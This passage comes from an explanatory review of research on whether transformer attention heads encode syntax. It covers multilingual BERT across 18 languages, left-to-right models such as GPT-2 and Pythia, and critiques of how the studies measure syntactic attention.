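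In BERT, the kernel could compare the two attention heads that each handle some of the objects. A large overlap between their query subspaces would mean that the heads use similar information from the word vectors. It would not show that the shared directions represent objects, because the kernel is computed from the model's weights alone, without any sentences. Testing that would still require a method such as contrastive covariance.

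## Do the findings hold for other languages and other models?

Most of what researchers know about grammar inside language models comes from English text and from BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles that appeared by the end of July 2025. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review, or 58% when its variants are included. English is the only language in 69% of the articles. Only 13% compare models that read in both directions, like BERT, with left-to-right models.

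The review includes 140 papers that study models' internal workings, and 79% of these report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Publication bias makes this figure hard to interpret. If half of all such experiments found clear evidence, and researchers published all of these but only a quarter of the rest, 80% of published results would be positive. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge the bias but still conclude that the models encode a non-trivial amount of syntax. They also report that 81% of the methods are purely observational, so most of the evidence concerns whether syntax can be read from the models, not whether the models use it.

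English is probably a favourable case. Graichen and colleagues analysed 1,557 accuracy scores from grammar tests in 113 languages and found that accuracy was about 6.5 percentage points higher for each step up a scale of how many digital resources a language has. These scores measure models' outputs, not their attention weights.

Studies also define syntactic attention heads differently. Limisiewicz and Mareček list shares of syntactic heads ranging from 0–8% in one study of translation models to 46% in a study of BERT, so these figures are weak evidence of which model encodes more syntax.

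### Eighteen languages in one model

Multilingual BERT has the same design as BERT-base but was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Limisiewicz and colleagues combined several of its attention heads and beat simple baselines in most of their nine languages. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) extracted whole trees from single attention heads for 18 languages. They used the PUD treebanks, which contain the same 1,000 sentences in each language.

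To avoid choosing a direction, they multiplied the two weights for each pair of words. In the matrix for "chefs cook pasta" from the first section, this gives 0.665 × 0.212 = 0.141 for "chefs" and "cook", 0.576 × 0.844 = 0.486 for "cook" and "pasta", and 0.010 for "chefs" and "pasta". The maximum spanning tree keeps the first two links, which form the correct parse. But a pair scores highly only if the words attend to each other, so the method may do badly with an attention head that links objects to verbs but not verbs to objects.

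The table gives the UUAS for some of the languages. The last column shows the score of the best attention head after Ravishankar and colleagues trained the model as a parser.

| Language | Linking neighbours (%) | Best attention head (%) | After parser training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40 | 53 | 78 |
| German | 36 | 49 | 76 |
| English | 36 | 47 | 71 |
| Spanish | 40 | 50 | 77 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 | 64 |
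| Hindi | 46 | 48 | 72 |
| Turkish | 52 | 55 | 55 |
| Italian | 40 | 41 | 58 |
| French | 40 | 41 | 45 |
| Japanese | 43 | 45 | 42 |
| Chinese | 41 | 42 | 38 |

Before parser training, the best attention head beat the baseline in all 18 languages, but its margin was three points or less in eight of them. The best head was also chosen from 144 heads and scored on the same sentences. If a treebank has about 20,000 links, choosing the head this way could add roughly one point by chance, which is the whole margin in French, Italian and Chinese.

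The contrast between French and Spanish is strange, since the two languages have similar grammar, and Ravishankar and colleagues found no explanation for it. Limisiewicz and colleagues got good results for French from the same model, so the cause may be a problem in matching tokens to words. For Chinese and Japanese, Ravishankar and colleagues suspect that the tokens themselves are the problem. Multilingual BERT treats each Chinese character, including those used in Japanese, as a separate token, so some of its attention may go into combining characters into words.

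The results for subjects are more convincing. In Hindi, the object usually comes between the subject and the verb, and the best fixed offset finds only 10% of subjects, compared with 39% in English. Yet the same attention head, 3-9, recovers 52% of subject links in Hindi and 60% in English. This is good evidence that a specialist head can track a relation across different word orders.

The evidence for objects is weaker here than in English BERT, where they have the clearest specialist head. The best attention heads recover 64% of object links on average, compared with 51% for fixed offsets, and the best head for objects tends to differ between languages. Part of the drop may come from the method, which requires a whole tree from each attention head.

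Chi and colleagues found that the word vectors of multilingual BERT also share much of their syntactic subspace across languages. But both results come from a single model that learned all its languages together, so they don't show that a model trained only on Hindi would develop an attention head specialized for subjects like the one found for English.

### Training attention to match the trees

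Htut and colleagues had found that fine-tuning BERT on two language-understanding tasks barely changed how well its attention matched syntax. Ravishankar and colleagues chose a task that requires syntax. They added a parser on top of multilingual BERT and trained both on the PUD trees, either updating the whole model or freezing everything except one set of parameters. Averaged over the 18 languages, the best attention head then scored as follows:

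| Parameters trained in multilingual BERT | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before parser training) | 49.4 |
| Keys | 55.4 |
| Dense layers | 60.1 |
| Queries | 62.7 |
| Queries and keys | 63.2 |
| Values | 63.6 |
| All | 66.3 |

Ravishankar and colleagues were surprised that training the values worked so well, because attention weights are computed from queries and keys. It probably worked because values change the word vectors passed to the next layer, which computes its queries and keys from those vectors. When only the values were trained, the best attention head was in the last layer for 15 of the 18 languages, which fits this explanation. Training only queries and keys improved a few attention heads a lot but hardly changed the average head.

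The gains show that attention weights can hold much more of a parse tree than they normally do. The gains would probably be smaller on new text, because Ravishankar and colleagues extracted the trees from the same sentences they had used for training. On other treebanks, the parser found governors about equally well whichever parameters the researchers had trained, so it doesn't seem to need attention matrices that look like trees.

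### When words can attend only to earlier words

Most current language models read from left to right, so each word can attend only to itself and to earlier words. Applying this restriction to "chefs cook pasta" changes the first two rows of the attention matrix:

| Update of | from "chefs" | from "cook" | from "pasta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chefs" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "cook" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| "pasta" | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |

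In a left-to-right model, a word can't attend to later words, so each attention head has only one usable weight for each pair of words. In "chefs cook the fresh pasta", "pasta" can attend to its governor, "cook", but "chefs" can't, so any link between "chefs" and "cook" has to appear in the attention from "cook" to "chefs". In BERT, attention from dependents to governors usually matched syntax best. A left-to-right model can't use that direction for English determiners, or for most subjects and adjectives, because they come before their governors. A governor may also have several dependents, and an attention head can give its largest weight from "pasta" to "the" or to "fresh", but not to both.

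In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox look for the strongest weight either to or from a word. This favours earlier words. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the tenth token can attend only to itself and the nine before it, so it gives each an average weight of 0.1. Later tokens can attend to 517 tokens on average, so they would typically give the tenth token a weight of about 0.002. Aoyama and Wilcox report that correcting for this bias made little difference.

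They also tracked the models during training. In Pythia, attention began to match syntax after about 512 million tokens, and accuracy on BLiMP's grammar tests rose immediately afterwards. Chen and colleagues saw the same order in BERT. In the small GPT-2 models, however, BLiMP accuracy had already risen considerably before attention changed, so syntactic attention can't account for all their grammatical ability.

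### Syntax and distance in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how much of GPT-2 small's attention falls on grammatically related words. For each attention head, they calculated

$$\text{dependency alignment} = \frac{\sum \alpha_{ij}\,\text{dep}(i,j)}{\sum \alpha_{ij}}$$

where dep(i, j) is 1 if an automatic parser links the two words and 0 otherwise. The sums cover 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. If an attention head's weights in a sentence add up to 5, and 2 of that links related words, its alignment there is 0.4. Vig and Belinkov left out attention to the first token, which received 57% of all the weight and seemed to serve as a default target.

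Alignment was highest in the middle layers, as in many studies of BERT. But the attention head with the highest alignment, 0.42, attends to the previous token. Neighbouring tokens have a 42% chance of being related in this data, so this head does as well as word order alone. Across all heads, alignment fell as the average distance of attention rose, with a correlation of −0.73. The middle layers may therefore score best mainly because they attend to nearby words.

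One attention head in the last layer puts its strongest weights on links from the end of a noun phrase back to the main noun, as from "Italy" to "price" in "the price of pasta from Italy". Those two words have no direct dependency link, because "from Italy" modifies "pasta", but the main noun helps to predict the verb that follows. This suggests that left-to-right models may track grammatical patterns that tests based on dependency links miss. The evidence is only a few example sentences that produced especially strong weights.

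### What an attention head reads and writes

Ren and colleagues combined attention weights with a measure of what each attention head adds to the output of InternLM2-1.8B. Take "cooked" and its object "pasta" in "The chef cooked pasta and". Their relation index has three steps:

1. Check that the attention head gives "cooked" its largest weight in the update of the current word, "and", and that this weight is more than 2.2 times the next largest. Otherwise, skip the example.
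2. Convert the attention head's output into probabilities for the words so far. Subtract their average and set negative results to zero.
3. Divide the result for "pasta" by the total for all the words.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.01 for "The", 0.06 for "chef", 0.02 for "cooked", 0.10 for "pasta" and 0.01 for "and". Only "chef" and "pasta" exceed the average of 0.04, by 0.02 and 0.06, so the index is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75.

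For subjects and objects, the highest values were close to 0.3, and modifiers scored somewhat lower. When Ren and colleagues replaced the dependent with the tenth word in the text, the index stayed below 0.1. This baseline is easy to beat because the tenth word may be an article or a preposition with no connection to the governor. An attention head that had only learned that "cooked" and "pasta" often occur together would also score well. The formula for the second step computes the output from the current word's vector, but the attention head passes on information from the word it attends to. If this isn't a misprint, the index doesn't measure what attending to the governor contributes.

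### Altered versions of English

In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) changed the language instead of the model. They found that across 186 languages, function words (short grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "is") are frequent, closely tied to particular structures and usually at the edge of a phrase. They then trained GPT-2 small on natural English and on altered versions that break one of these patterns.

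For each BLiMP phenomenon, they identified the attention head whose strongest connections most often involved function words. They used entropy to measure how much the identified heads varied. The entropy is 0 bits if the same head is always identified and 2 bits if four heads are identified equally often.

| Function words in the training text | BLiMP accuracy (%) | Entropy in three runs (bits) |
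|---|---|---|
| Natural English | 72.7 | 2.47, 2.05, 3.71 |
| Only five different ones | 70.9 | 3.42, 1.81, 3.40 |
| Ten invented variants of each | 69.7 | 3.57, 3.78, 3.26 |
| Moved next to their governors | 69.7 | 3.55, 4.47, 4.03 |
| Determined by the following word | 67.4 | 3.71, 3.78, 3.31 |
| Shuffled at random | 67.0 | 3.47, 3.69, 3.77 |

The researchers conclude that natural English produces specialised attention heads and that this pattern is stable across runs. Natural English had the lowest average entropy, but it had the lowest value in only one of the three runs. The test also counts attention to any function word, related or not, so an attention head that linked "pasta" to the wrong "the" would still get credit.

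The experiment shows that the statistics of a language affect how well a model learns its grammar, but it can't show how models handle languages such as Turkish, which express much of their grammatical information through word endings.

### Current large models

Few studies have tested whether attention heads in current large models track individual dependency relations. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* cites five studies on syntactic attention heads, but four of them date from 2018 and 2019 and concern translation models, BERT or RoBERTa. The largest model that Aoyama and Wilcox tested has only 410 million parameters. Vigneaux and colleagues tested models with up to 6 billion parameters, but they studied word vectors rather than attention heads.

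Most studies of larger models don't test whether attention encodes syntax. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) compares how much attention a model gives to subjects, verbs and connectives in Chinese and English, and finds similar trends across layers. However, the sentences in the two languages were closely matched in structure, and the comparison doesn't measure whether governors and dependents attend to each other.

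Other researchers have switched off model components. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), attention accounted for 35% of the total effect on a model's ability to transform sentences grammatically, and feed-forward blocks for 65%. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) tests Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with 8 billion parameters. Switching off the ten attention heads most useful for translation weakened the models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages tested. Switching off random heads in the same layers had an effect of about the same size, so the experiment gives little reason to think those ten have a special role in grammar.
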